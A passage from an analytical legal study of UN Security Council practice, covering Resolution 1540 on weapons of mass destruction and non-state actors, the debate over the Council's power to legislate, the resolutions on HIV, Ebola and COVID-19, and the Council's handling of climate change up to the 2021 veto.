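On 31 January 1992 the Council met for the first time at the level of heads of state and government. The leaders agreed on a presidential statement that the proliferation of all weapons of mass destruction "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" (UN Security Council, *Note by the President of the Security Council*, 1992).

This wording is about as plain as an Article 39 determination can be. But in the next sentence the members only "commit themselves" to working against the spread of the related technology and to taking appropriate action. That promise covered only the conduct of the fifteen states then on the Council and required nothing of other governments. The leaders did stress that all states should fulfil their arms control obligations, but those obligations came from elsewhere, mostly from treaties. They also promised "appropriate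 measures" if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, notified them of violations, but they did not specify the measures.

Elsewhere in the statement, the leaders said that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological sources of instability had also become "threats to peace and security". They left these to all UN members, working through the appropriate bodies. The word "threat" was therefore a poor guide to what the Council intended to do, since the leaders applied it to both poverty and nuclear proliferation and gave no orders about either.

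### What had changed by 2004

Three main treaties already covered these weapons: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. They bind only the governments that have joined them, and their negotiators were concerned mainly with what governments might build. By 2004 many diplomats were more worried about private groups. In the UN Security Council's open debate on the draft resolution (*4950th meeting*, 2004), Britain's representative cited the sarin attack on the Tokyo metro, the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States and al-Qaeda's training in the use of poisons. He said Osama bin Laden had called it a "duty" to obtain nuclear weapons.

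There was also a black market in nuclear parts. Pakistan had recently admitted that the father of its nuclear weapons programme was involved in a network that sold them to North Korea and Libya, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. The buyers were governments, so a rule aimed only at terrorists would not have covered these sales.

Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, argued that existing treaties already prescribed most of the laws that states needed. His argument is reasonable for chemical and biological weapons, because both conventions require their members to ban the prohibited activities at home. It is weaker for nuclear weapons, because neither Pakistan nor India had joined the NPT. Council decisions can bind governments even if they have not joined the relevant treaty.

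President George W. Bush asked the Council for a resolution in September 2003. By Akram's account, the five permanent members then negotiated among themselves for about five months before the ten elected members saw a draft. The sponsors revised it three times in the last few weeks before the vote. The UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004) records the unanimous vote and lists seven sponsors: France, the Philippines, Romania, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

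### What the resolution orders

The preamble begins by "affirming" that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery is a threat to international peace and security. It adds that illicit trafficking in them "also poses a threat", and ends by invoking Chapter VII. As in Resolution 1373 on terrorism, the drafters avoided the word "determining". France's ambassador said in the open debate that the reference to Chapter VII gave the Council a legal basis, namely that a threat to the peace existed. It is therefore safe to read the preamble as an Article 39 determination.

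The duties come in the first three paragraphs, each of which says that the Council "decides" that all states "shall" do something.

**Paragraph 1** bars governments from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors that attempt to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use the weapons or their means of delivery.

**Paragraph 2** requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using the weapons. The laws must also prohibit attempting, assisting or financing any of these acts, or taking part as an accomplice.

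The ban applies "in particular for terrorist purposes", so it is not limited to terrorism and also covers a chemist who makes a nerve agent to sell or out of curiosity. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, points out that the resolution can be applied without a definition of "terrorist". This avoids the worst problem of Resolution 1373. A prosecutor has to show what the person had or did and that no state had authorised it, but need not consider the person's politics.

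**Paragraph 3** covers the supply chain. States must set up domestic controls over the weapons, their means of delivery and "related materials", which include equipment and technology as well as substances. There are four kinds of control:

- accounting for the items and securing them in production, use, storage and transport;
- protecting them physically;
- policing borders to detect and stop trafficking and illegal brokering;
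- controlling exports, transit and re-export, including who the end user is and who finances or transports the goods, with penalties for violations.

This paragraph affects ordinary economic life much more than the criminal law in paragraph 2 does. South Africa's representative warned in the open debate that it could affect hospitals, universities, veterinary clinics and agricultural research centres, because many of the materials it covers have both peaceful and military uses.

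The resolution defines the materials in a footnote but does not list them. They are items that could be used for such weapons and that either appear on national control lists or fall under "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements". The arrangements probably include groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules. Pakistan objected that states outside such groups could not be made to accept their lists. In paragraph 6 the Council calls on states to develop national lists "when necessary", which is a recommendation. The duty to control the materials is binding, but the goods it covers therefore differ from country to country.

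Governments also have latitude over how strict to be. The words "appropriate" and "effective" recur in paragraphs 2 and 3, and Switzerland complained that they were not precise enough. France's ambassador defended the approach, saying that the Council was setting goals and leaving each state free to choose its penalties, regulations and practical measures. This latitude made the text easier to accept, but it also makes a breach harder to prove. For example, a state with no law against private production of biological weapons plainly violates paragraph 2, but it is unclear whether a state with a weak export licensing office violates paragraph 3.

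### Who counts as a non-state actor

For the purposes of the resolution, a non-state actor is an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. The test is whether the actor had lawful state authority for the particular act, regardless of whether they work for the government or a private firm.

A private company that enriches uranium under a government licence is not acting as a non-state actor. If it secretly ships centrifuge parts abroad without permission, it becomes one for that transaction. So does a state-employed scientist who sells designs without authorization. The drafters thus covered the kind of trade that Pakistan had uncovered, which a simple distinction between governments and terrorists would have covered poorly.

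The word "lawful" is the weak point, because the footnote does not say whether a government's permission is enough or must also comply with international law. If permission is enough, a state could put a private laboratory outside paragraph 2 by authorising it to make a weapon. The state would still breach the Chemical Weapons Convention if it was a party and the weapon was chemical, but a state outside the relevant treaty would face fewer legal limits.

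The definition also does not limit the whole resolution to non-state actors. Paragraphs 1 and 2 use the term "non-state actor", but paragraph 3 refers only to preventing "proliferation", and its export controls make no exception for government buyers. Pakistan maintained after the vote that the text was designed specifically for terrorists and other non-state actors. Spain had told the open debate that "non-proliferation" was the right word because states can proliferate too. Spain's reading fits the wording of paragraph 3 better.

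### The clause protecting treaties

Paragraph 5 bars any interpretation of the resolution's obligations that would conflict with or alter the rights and obligations of parties to the NPT and the chemical and biological weapons conventions. It also preserves the responsibilities of the IAEA and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the chemical weapons convention.

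Without this clause, a state might have argued that its duties under Resolution 1540 overrode a treaty right, because Article 103 of the Charter puts Charter obligations first. The obvious concern was an NPT member's right to peaceful nuclear technology.

The clause does not exempt states outside the treaties. India and Pakistan had to criminalise private trafficking and control their exports like everyone else. New Zealand welcomed this as a way to restrain states that had deliberately stayed out. These states do not have to join the treaties, and the sponsors changed several passages to make this clear. For example, paragraph 8 asks states to promote treaties "to which they are parties".

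The remaining paragraphs are mostly weaker. In paragraph 7 the Council "invites" states to help others if they can, and in paragraphs 8 to 10 it "calls upon" states to support treaties, hold dialogue and cooperate against trafficking. Pakistan said after the vote that legal obligations arose only from paragraphs 1 to 5, which the sponsors had grouped together at its request. No other member contradicted this at the meeting. Under the Namibia test, the line between orders and recommendations is unusually clear in this resolution.

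The reporting provision is the only one whose binding force is doubtful. In paragraph 4, the Council "decides" to create a committee of all its members but "calls upon" states to send a first report within six months. Pakistan listed the paragraph among the central obligations, while the United States said that states were "required" to strengthen controls but "asked" to report.

### The open debate

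Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland requested an open debate on the draft resolution. It took place on 22 April 2004, six days before the vote, and about fifty states spoke. The United Nations' *Concerns over Draft's Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent* describes wide support for the draft's aim and doubts about its method.

India's ambassador, V. K. Nambiar, said the Council was both defining the rules and monitoring compliance with them, and asked "who will monitor the monitors?" He feared that law-making by the Council would upset its balance with the General Assembly. On the eve of the vote, Nambiar (2004) went further in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*, calling legislative power "a function not envisaged in the Charter". He wrote that India generally supported the draft but would not accept outside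 norms on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction if they conflicted with its constitution, national interests or sovereignty.

The letter had little legal effect. A state can sometimes attach a reservation when it joins a treaty, but the Charter offers no such option for a Council decision. In practice, India had little need for a reservation, because paragraph 2 lets states act "in accordance with their national procedures" and India said it was already committed to effective export controls. India later had the General Assembly take note of Resolution 1540 in a separate resolution on terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. India's Permanent Mission to the UN presented that resolution as a statement from a "universal and democratic" body.

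Pakistan's main objection was that the five states proposing to supervise everyone else were themselves nuclear powers, and their vetoes meant the Council could never enforce disarmament against them. Akram also denied that there was a threat to the peace under Article 39, because the danger of private groups obtaining these weapons might be real but was "not imminent". That argument is weak, because Article 39 covers "any threat to the peace" and does not mention imminence, and a Council that had to wait until a group was about to use a biological weapon would usually act too late. Pakistan's objection about the veto is stronger, and none of the sponsors really answered it.

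Many speakers also feared that the text would be used to justify force. Cuba thought that some states might treat it as permission to board ships and aircraft under the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led scheme for intercepting suspect cargo. The sponsors replied that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) also states that the resolution does not authorise force.

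The sponsors gave way on some points and held firm on others:

| What states asked for | Who asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a reference to interdiction | China | Deleted |
| Group the binding paragraphs together | Pakistan | Done |
| Give the committee two years, not six months | Germany, Chile, the EU and others | Done |
| Put disarmament in the main text | Germany | Mentioned in the preamble only |
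| Limit Chapter VII to the first three paragraphs | Brazil, Algeria | Refused |
| Specify the controlled materials in a list | Peru, South Africa | Left to treaties, arrangements and national lists |
| Guarantee affected people access to national courts | Sweden | Left out |
| Call for an early treaty on the subject | Algeria | Left out |

Sweden's request deserved more attention than it got. The new resolution required states to prosecute people and block transactions but did not mention remedies for mistakes, a gap that the terrorism sanctions also had at the time.

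After the vote, Council members disagreed about whether the Council had legislated for all states. Spain welcomed the unanimity because the Council "is legislating for the entire international community". Pakistan also voted for the resolution but said the Council "cannot legislate for the world". Its representative, Akram, reconciled his vote with that view by noting that the resolution left specific legislation to individual states.

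### Whether the Council may make law for all states

Lawyers had taken up this question after Resolution 1373. Paul Szasz, a former UN legal official, said in the title of a 2002 article that the Council had started legislating. In the 1990s the Council created criminal tribunals, drew borders and decided on compensation, but Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, argues that until 2001 it had always acted on a conflict tied to a particular territory.

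The Oxford lawyer Stefan Talmon defended the newer practice in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005). He reserved the word "legislation" for obligations that are general and abstract, meaning that they are neutrally worded, apply to an indefinite number of cases and usually have no time limit. By this definition, an order to freeze the funds of everyone who commits terrorist acts is legislation, but an order to freeze bin Laden's funds is not.

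His case for the Council rests on Article 25, in which members promise to carry out its decisions, and on broad readings of two other articles. He argues that a threat to the peace under Article 39 can be a general danger as well as a particular crisis, and that the "measures" the Council may order under Article 41 can include general duties. If he is right, an order to pass laws binds states like any other Council decision. Critics have attacked each step, and some reject the whole idea.

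Indonesia told the open debate that legal obligations "can only be created and assumed on a voluntary basis". Talmon replies that states consented when they accepted Article 25. They did agree to carry out the Council's decisions, but only "in accordance with the present Charter". Joining the UN therefore counts as consent to Council legislation only if Articles 39 and 41 give the Council the power to legislate.

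**General dangers.** In 2003 Matthew Happold and others argued that the Council may act only on specific situations and conflicts. Talmon disagrees, pointing to how UN members have used the phrase "threat to the peace". He cites the 1992 statement, a 1998 resolution that again called the spread of these weapons a threat, and Assembly texts on subjects such as mercenaries. He adds that Article 1 of the Charter covers preventing threats as well as removing them, and that prevention may require the Council to act before a particular crisis arises.

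The argument from prevention is good, but the argument from practice is weaker than it looks because many of these texts imposed no duties. A government that let the Council call proliferation a threat in 1992 took on no obligation by doing so, and its silence is poor evidence that it accepted law-making by the Council twelve years later.

Talmon's better evidence comes from cases in which the Council did impose general duties. In January 2002, 37 states spoke in a debate on Resolution 1373, and none objected that the Council had legislated. Later that year, and again in 2003, the Council protected peacekeepers from prosecution by the International Criminal Court for twelve months if their states had not joined the court. Many governments complained that the Council had identified no threat to peace, but according to Talmon they did not dispute its power to impose general obligations. Some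 states did object in 2004, but the Council's members then approved Resolution 1540 unanimously.

**General duties.** Critics say that an order to write criminal law is different in kind from the measures listed in Article 41 and resembles what states agree to in treaties. Talmon relies on the Tadić ruling that the list is only illustrative. He also argues that if the Council can order states to freeze the assets of each person who commits a particular terrorist act, it can order them to freeze the assets of everyone who commits such acts.

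That last step does not follow. A judge who may sentence each thief has no power to enact a law on theft, even one that would only generalise the sentences. Legal systems often separate the two powers because a general rule applies to people and situations that nobody has examined. The open-ended wording of Article 41 is a much stronger ground, and probably a sufficient one, because it rules out armed force but not general duties.

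Some critics see the Council as a police force that should deal with emergencies and leave rule-making to others. The Tadić judges also said that the UN has no legislature in the technical sense. Talmon replies that the Council's powers depend on the Charter's articles, not on a general picture of its role. He notes that the same judges accepted the Council's limited power to take binding decisions under Chapter VII. His reply is convincing as an argument about legal authority.

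**Representation.** Critics object that only fifteen states sit on the Council and five of them have a veto. Talmon accepts the criticism but says it applies equally to everything the Council does, including authorising wars, which surely needs at least as much democratic legitimacy as a rule on terrorist finance. Permanent laws raise a further problem, however, because they stay in force until the Council changes them, whereas sanctions usually end when the target complies. A single permanent member can veto the change, so states that come to regard such a law as a mistake may have no way to repeal it.

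The Council probably had the power to adopt Resolution 1540. The wording of Articles 39 and 41 allows it, and the unanimous vote strengthened the precedent. The critics' stronger argument is that a treaty would have been a fairer way to make such rules.

Even supporters of the resolution treated it as an exception. Algeria said the Charter gives the Council no mandate to legislate but accepted this text because the danger was urgent and no international rules covered it. Switzerland would accept legislation by the Council "only in exceptional circumstances" and wanted the rules to be provisional. New Zealand called the resolution a stopgap, and Singapore said a treaty would be ideal but could take years. The Charter does not contain these conditions, so a later resolution would not be invalid for failing to meet them. But they suggest what the Council would have to show to win similar support,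 including for proposals to model an AI resolution on this one.

Talmon also identifies legal limits on the Council's power. A rule must have a genuine link to peace, so the Council could regulate payments connected with terrorism but not banking in general. Article 26 creates another limit. It has the Council draw up plans for regulating armaments and submit them to the members, but these plans are not binding. This makes it legally easier for the Council to keep weapons from private groups than to tell all governments to give up their own.

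The Council has used the power sparingly. Talmon counted four cases by 2005: the resolutions on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction and the two on the criminal court. Hou (2023) uses a broader category that also includes later resolutions against migrant smuggling.

### Reports and compliance

The Council set up the 1540 Committee under paragraph 4 for no longer than two years. Germany hoped that the committee would have finished its task by then, and Pakistan hoped that a treaty would relieve the Council of its "exceptional responsibilities". In April 2006 the Council extended the mandate for another two years in Resolution 1673, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. After further extensions, the current mandate, under Resolution 2663 of November 2022, runs until 30 November 2032, a date that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also gives. The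 duties in paragraphs 1 to 3 have no end date and would continue if the committee closed.

The committee relies mainly on what governments tell it. For example, Kazakhstan's Permanent Mission to the UN wrote in its *Report of Kazakhstan on the implementation of Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2019) that the country takes "appropriate and effective measures" to prevent proliferation, which is almost the resolution's own wording. Such a report can direct the committee to the relevant laws, but it cannot show whether customs officers enforce them or whether a laboratory locks its stores. The number of reports filed therefore measures participation better than it measures compliance.

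The resolution gives the committee no power to inspect. Pakistan said when the resolution was adopted that it would refuse any demand for access to its nuclear sites and would withhold information that might harm its security, though it promised to report on time. Its position was compatible with the text. Britain and the United States had said in the open debate that they did not expect every state to have all its laws in place by its first report.

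Some governments lack the money or staff to run export controls, so a legal order alone achieves little there. The Council recognised this in paragraph 7, but offers of help are voluntary. India had warned that the reporting demands of earlier counter-terrorism resolutions had produced repetitive paperwork "without commensurate results on the ground".

South Africa pointed out that a terrorist group is unlikely to apply for an export licence in its own name and will probably use a front company. Even with good legislation, the right control list and the correct form, an official can still approve the shipment unless another government shares intelligence about the real buyer. Paragraph 10 calls for cooperation against trafficking, but the Council did not order states to share intelligence.

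## Epidemics: HIV, Ebola and COVID-19 in the Security Council

The Security Council backed its designations of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction with orders to every state, but it has ordered almost nothing in response to epidemics. In 2014 it determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security, but it only asked governments to send help and reopen their borders. Help arrived on a large scale, yet dozens of countries still had travel restrictions the following spring. In 2020 the Council took more than three months to agree on a text about COVID-19. It made a weaker finding than it had on Ebola, although it did demand a ceasefire.

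### The wording of the three resolutions

The Council held its first meeting on a health issue, AIDS in Africa, in January 2000. That July it unanimously adopted its first resolution on health, Resolution 1308, which the US had proposed, according to the United Nations (2000). It also unanimously adopted Resolutions 2177 on Ebola and 2532 on COVID-19.

| | HIV: 1308 (2000) | Ebola: 2177 (2014) | COVID-19: 2532 (2020) |
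|---|---|---|---|
| Opening word of the finding | "Stressing" | "Determining" | "Considering" |
| The danger | The pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security" | The outbreak's extent "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | The pandemic's extent "is likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" |
| Strongest verb addressed to states or fighters | "Encourages" | "Calls on" and "urges" | "Demands" |
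| Use of "decides" | None | Only to keep the matter on the agenda | Only to keep the matter on the agenda |

The wording on HIV is the mildest, since it describes a possible risk rather than an existing threat. Most of the operative paragraphs in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1308 (2000)* concern peacekeepers. The Council encouraged governments to consider voluntary testing and counselling for the troops they send on missions and asked the Secretary-General to improve training, but it did not order any state to act.

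The phrase about COVID-19 comes from Chapter VI of the Charter. Only the Ebola resolution contains an Article 39 determination.

### The Ebola resolution

By mid-September 2014 Ebola cases were doubling about every three weeks, mainly in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The Council adopted Resolution 2177 on 18 September. The United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014) reproduces the text and summarises the debate.

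The Council linked the disease to peace through its effects on fragile countries. In the preamble, it said the outbreak was undermining their stability, could reverse peacebuilding gains, and might lead to civil unrest if not contained. France's ambassador likewise called the outbreak a threat to peace, particularly because some of the countries were just emerging from conflict. On this reasoning, an equally deadly outbreak in a stable country would not necessarily qualify as a threat to peace.

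The American ambassador, Samantha Power, told the meeting that 130 countries had co-sponsored the resolution, the most ever. Scrip's *Ebola*, an article in the pharmaceutical trade press, gives the number as 134. Both figures are about two-thirds of the UN's members. Co-sponsoring a resolution lets states outside the Council show their support, but it does not affect whether the resolution binds them.

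In Resolution 2177 the Council used the word "determining" but did not invoke Chapter VII, whereas in Resolutions 1373 and 1540 it had invoked Chapter VII and avoided that word. Under the Namibia opinion, the missing reference to Chapter VII does not settle whether Resolution 2177 is binding, but the other factors in the test suggest that it is a recommendation. The Council did not remind states of their duties under Article 25, and every instruction to them begins with a verb such as "encourages", "calls on" or "urges".

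In paragraph 4, the Council calls on states to lift general travel and border restrictions that isolated the affected countries, and "also calls on" airlines and shipping companies to keep their routes open. The Council cannot give orders to companies directly, so the paragraph is most naturally read as an appeal to both states and companies.

In paragraph 9 the Council urged states to follow the temporary recommendations of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, which had advised against any general ban on travel or trade. These recommendations do not bind states either, but the International Health Regulations bound the 196 states that had accepted them. Article 43 of the regulations allows a government to go further than WHO advises, but only on scientific grounds and only if no reasonable, less restrictive alternative would give the same protection. A government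 that significantly interferes with international traffic must also report the measure and its reasons to WHO within 48 hours.

### Travel bans after the vote

Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, checked the rules of 187 states in March and April 2015, about six months after the vote. They found that 43 barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola, and another 15 imposed other substantial restrictions, such as compulsory quarantine or a medical certificate requirement. These 58 states, 31 per cent of those checked, had exceeded or disregarded WHO's advice.

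The study measured compliance with that advice, not with Resolution 2177, and it cannot show how many governments lifted restrictions because of the Council's call. But paragraph 4 was plainly about measures such as an entry ban on everyone coming from an affected country.

Four of the 58 were Australia, Chad, Rwanda and South Korea, which had all voted for the resolution as Council members. Australia's ambassador had warned at the meeting that blanket travel restrictions in the region made it harder to fly in medical staff. On 28 October Australia suspended visa applications from citizens of the affected countries, though it denied that this was a travel ban. South Korea's ambassador had said that borders should stay open, but by the following spring his country was quarantining travellers from the affected region.

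Canada stopped processing visas on 31 October for people who had been in an affected country in the previous three months. Tejpar and Hoffman (2017), in *Canada’s Violation of International Law during the 2014–16 Ebola Outbreak*, argue that this broke Article 43. They cite influenza research in which travel restrictions delayed the spread by days or weeks but did not stop it. Ebola spreads differently, so this evidence is indirect. But their conclusion is supported by the fact that people with Ebola are infectious only once they have symptoms, which made screening and monitoring a reasonable alternative.

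Most of the measures that interfered with travel began in October 2014, the month after the resolution, according to a committee that reviewed the regulations for WHO. Fear is the most likely explanation, because doctors had just diagnosed the first cases in the United States and Spain. When WHO asked governments to verify measures that looked excessive, only 40 per cent replied. Some said that suspending flights or visas was not a health measure, so the regulations did not apply. In December 2015, 34 countries still had disproportionate restrictions.

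The binding regulations did not secure compliance either. WHO acknowledged that they gave it little leverage over governments that closed their borders. A Council order to reopen borders would have carried more legal weight than paragraph 4, but governments under pressure from frightened voters might have ignored it too.

### Money, attention and the UN mission

Far more money arrived after September 2014. Lupel and Snyder (2017), in *The Mission to Stop Ebola*, report that donors had delivered $155 million by that month. By January 2015 the total had reached $5.1 billion, but donors had paid out only 49 per cent of it, or about $2.5 billion. Payments had therefore increased about sixteenfold. The exact increase is uncertain because records of Ebola funding disagree widely. *A systematic examination of international funding flows for Ebola virus and Zika* gives estimates of $2.5 billion to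 $13.1 billion for payments between 2014 and 2019, depending on the source.

The Council deserves only part of the credit. Before the vote, President Barack Obama had announced that the United States would send 3,000 troops, and Britain, China and Cuba had also promised help. The epidemic was becoming more alarming every week, which would probably have brought in more money anyway.

There is some evidence, however, that high-level political attention made a difference. WHO had declared an international health emergency, its highest level of alert, on 8 August, but its appeals for money went largely unmet until later in the year. Lupel and Snyder describe the meetings of the Council and the General Assembly and the launch of a UN mission as a turning point from fear and paralysis to cooperation. The effect of the designation is hard to separate from that of the mission because they came within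 a day of each other.

The UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER) was the UN's first emergency health mission. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon proposed it in letters dated 17 September, the day before the Council's vote, and the General Assembly authorised it on 19 September. It therefore did not depend legally on the Council's finding of a threat. The Assembly could also fund it from the contributions it requires all members to make to the UN budget, which let the mission buy vehicles and supplies before voluntary donations arrived. The Council imposed no financial duty on states in this case.

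By 1 December the response had 254 safe burial teams working. More than 70 per cent of people with Ebola were being isolated and treated in Guinea, Liberia and all but four districts of Sierra Leone. The mission missed its target of isolating every case by 1 January 2015. Local health workers, charities such as Médecins Sans Frontières, and foreign governments, some of which had been there for months, were also responsible for much of the progress. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

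The mission had serious faults. It put its headquarters in Ghana, far from the patients, and managed the response from the top down. It was slow to recruit epidemiologists and to consult local communities, and it duplicated arrangements that the UN's humanitarian office already had. It closed on 31 July 2015.

A report by the Secretary-General nevertheless found that creating the mission had played a "catalytic role" in raising money and staff, and several UN agencies said it had helped them to raise funds (United Nations, 2016). This firsthand evidence is useful, but it concerns the mission more than the designation. It is also not independent of Lupel and Snyder's account, because Lupel's institute helped to conduct the study.

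When Ebola broke out in a war zone in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Council this time identified the armed conflict, rather than the disease, as the threat to peace, according to Pavone in *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*. In Resolution 2439 (2018), the Council called on armed groups to respect international law and sought safe access for medical staff, as *Public Health Round-up* reported.

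### COVID-19 and the global ceasefire

On 23 March 2020, Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for a global ceasefire so that countries at war could deal with the pandemic. UN News (2020) reported that the Council endorsed the appeal 100 days later, on 1 July, when it adopted Resolution 2532.

In *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolution 2532*, Negri attributes the delay to a dispute between the United States and China. The United States accused WHO of being under Chinese influence and objected to any mention of the agency, even an indirect one. It also wanted the text to refer to states' commitments to transparency and accountability in handling the pandemic, but China opposed this. France and Tunisia, which had combined their drafts, eventually got agreement by leaving out both points. The preamble does cite a General Assembly resolution of 2 April that recognised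 WHO's role, and China welcomed this in its statement on the vote. The United States complained that the text did not mention transparency or data-sharing.

Pavone argues that the sponsors could have kept a reference to WHO and let the United States vote against it, but this relies on the mistaken claim that the veto applies only to binding decisions. Only procedural matters are exempt from the veto. Russia, for example, vetoed a draft on climate change and security in 2021.

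In paragraph 1 of the resolution, the Council "demands" an immediate end to hostilities in all situations on its agenda. In paragraph 2, it calls upon all parties to armed conflicts to observe a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days. Paragraph 3 exempts military operations against Islamic State, al-Qaeda and other terrorist groups designated by the Council. Russia and the United States had worried that a ceasefire would hamper their operations in countries such as Syria.

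Scholars disagree about the legal force of the demand. Pavone calls the resolution a recommendation, because the Council used the language of Chapter VI and did not determine that the pandemic was a threat. Negri points out that the demand resembles the provisional measures the Council can call for under Article 40, in Chapter VII, and argues that the operative paragraphs should count for more than the preamble.

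Negri's approach is closer to the Namibia test. "Demands" is also stronger than the "calls upon" in the next paragraph, and the drafters presumably chose the two verbs deliberately. But the Council cited no Charter article and threatened no consequences. Paragraph 1 is arguably binding, and it is the only provision in the three resolutions that could reasonably be read as an order. It follows a weaker finding than the one on Ebola.

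The demand seems to have had little effect on the fighting. Pavone writes that early signs of compliance soon faded and that violence increased in many countries. His main example is Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory disputed between Armenia and Azerbaijan, where the fighting in 2020 was the worst since a ceasefire in 1994. Guterres had to repeat his appeal in September. One war is not enough to establish whether fighting increased worldwide, or how much there would have been without the resolution. The effect is also harder to judge because the Council asked the Secretary-General for updates on the UN's pandemic work and its peace operations, but not specifically on who was observing the ceasefire.

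### Whether diseases belong on the Council's agenda

Supporters of these designations rely mainly on the events of 2014, when a health emergency became a matter for presidents and foreign ministers, and money, troops and medical staff followed. Pavone accepts that the Council's role was symbolic, since it ordered no measures, but considers it crucial in raising funds and building momentum.

Critics call this the "securitisation" of health, meaning that governments start to treat a disease as a security problem. Pavone reports that some critics fear the Security Council will take over WHO's work, and that they would rather leave health to the General Assembly or the Economic and Social Council. Resolution 2177 gives little support to that fear, because in it the Security Council recognised WHO's central role and urged states to follow its advice. Pavone sensibly suggests that WHO manage the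 medical response and the Security Council deal with the effects of disease on conflicts.

Describing an epidemic as a security threat may also encourage governments to close their borders, which the Council was trying to prevent. The wave of restrictions in October 2014 is consistent with this. But reports of travel measures had already risen sharply after WHO declared a health emergency in August, so any official alarm may have this effect.

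Critics also say the Ebola response focused on the virus and neglected people's other needs. Clinics diverted staff from other diseases, some of which were causing more illness and death, and food supplies and livelihoods got less attention. Lupel and Snyder think this criticism is partly valid but reply that stopping the outbreak was urgent. The Council's designation was probably not to blame, since the Council had mentioned food security in Resolution 2177 and asked the affected governments to deal with the wider social and economic damage.

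The events of 2020 are a better argument against relying on the Council. Two permanent members were quarrelling over the disease itself, and their dispute delayed a ceasefire appeal that most governments supported. Meanwhile, the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on the pandemic, but it could not have enforced a ceasefire.

Pavone thinks the Council should have called COVID-19 a threat to peace under Article 39 so that it could threaten sanctions against those who kept fighting. That finding would have given the Council the legal power to impose sanctions, but it had made the same finding about Ebola in 2014 and imposed no measures. Sanctions in 2020 would also have required China, Russia and the United States not to use their vetoes, when China and the United States could not agree on whether a resolution on the pandemic should mention WHO.

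## Climate change: the Security Council, the right to a healthy environment and the World Court

Climate change has come before the Security Council, the UN's human rights bodies and the International Court of Justice (the World Court), and only the Court said that states have binding duties to deal with it. The Security Council has debated climate change since 2007 but has never determined that it is a threat to peace, and in 2021 Russia vetoed a mild draft resolution on the subject. The Human Rights Council and the General Assembly recognised a human right to a healthy environment, but several governments that voted for the recognition denied that the right was law. In 2025 the Court advised that treaties and customary law already required states to protect the climate.

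### Two debates and a cautious statement

Britain called the Security Council's first debate on climate change in April 2007. Its foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said the issue concerned "our collective security" and that the Council was not trying to pre-empt other UN bodies, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change on Peace* (2007). China's representative replied that the Council lacked professional competence in the matter and was the wrong place for decisions that needed wide participation. Speaking for the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, Pakistan accused the Council of encroaching on the work of the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council.

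These objections were partly about who would pay. States were already negotiating on climate under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a 1992 treaty that almost all of them had joined. It contains the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every state must act but rich countries must do more. The Security Council has no such principle, and most developing countries have no seat there.

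Small island states disagreed. Papua New Guinea's representative said on behalf of the Pacific Islands Forum that climate change threatened small islands as much as guns and bombs threatened large nations. The Forum wanted the Council to keep climate change under review, but did not expect it to join the climate negotiations. The Council adopted no text that day.

Germany arranged a second debate in July 2011. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told the Council that climate change "is a threat to international peace and security". Marcus Stephen, the president of Nauru, asked the Council to recognise this formally, appoint a special representative on climate and security, and commission an assessment of the UN's capacity to respond.

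The Council did none of these things in its presidential statement of 20 July 2011 (S/PRST/2011/15), reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council, in Statement, Says ‘Contextual Information’ on Possible Security Implications* (2011). It was concerned that climate change might eventually "aggravate certain existing threats" to peace. On this wording, climate change is not itself a threat but might later make other threats worse. The Council used similarly guarded language about islands losing territory to the sea, citing "possible security implications".

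This was more cautious than the statement of January 1992, in which the Council's leaders had counted ecological instability among the "threats to peace and security". Since then the Council had based orders to every state on similar findings about terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, which may explain why governments had become more careful with the phrase. In the 2011 statement, the Council asked nothing of governments and requested only that the Secretary-General include information on the security effects of climate change in his reports, where these effects drove a conflict or hampered the Council's work.

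### The 2021 veto

Ireland and Niger drafted the first resolution on climate and security as a general subject, and 113 states sponsored it. The sponsors said in the preamble to the UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2021) that droughts, floods and rising seas could cause hunger and displacement and contribute to future conflicts, "posing a key risk to global peace, security, and stability". This statement was not an Article 39 determination. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* (2021) reports that the Council was acting under Chapter VII, but the draft does not mention that chapter.

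Most of the draft concerned the UN's own work. The Secretary-General would have had to:

- make climate-related security risk "a central component" of the UN's strategies for preventing conflict;
- report within two years on the risks in countries and regions on the Council's agenda, with recommendations;
- improve the collection of data on how climate change affects armed conflicts;
- check that peacekeeping staff had suitable training.

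The draft encouraged states to take climate risks into account in their own programmes "as appropriate", but did not require them to cut emissions or pay for anything. It used "decides" only to keep the matter on the Council's agenda.

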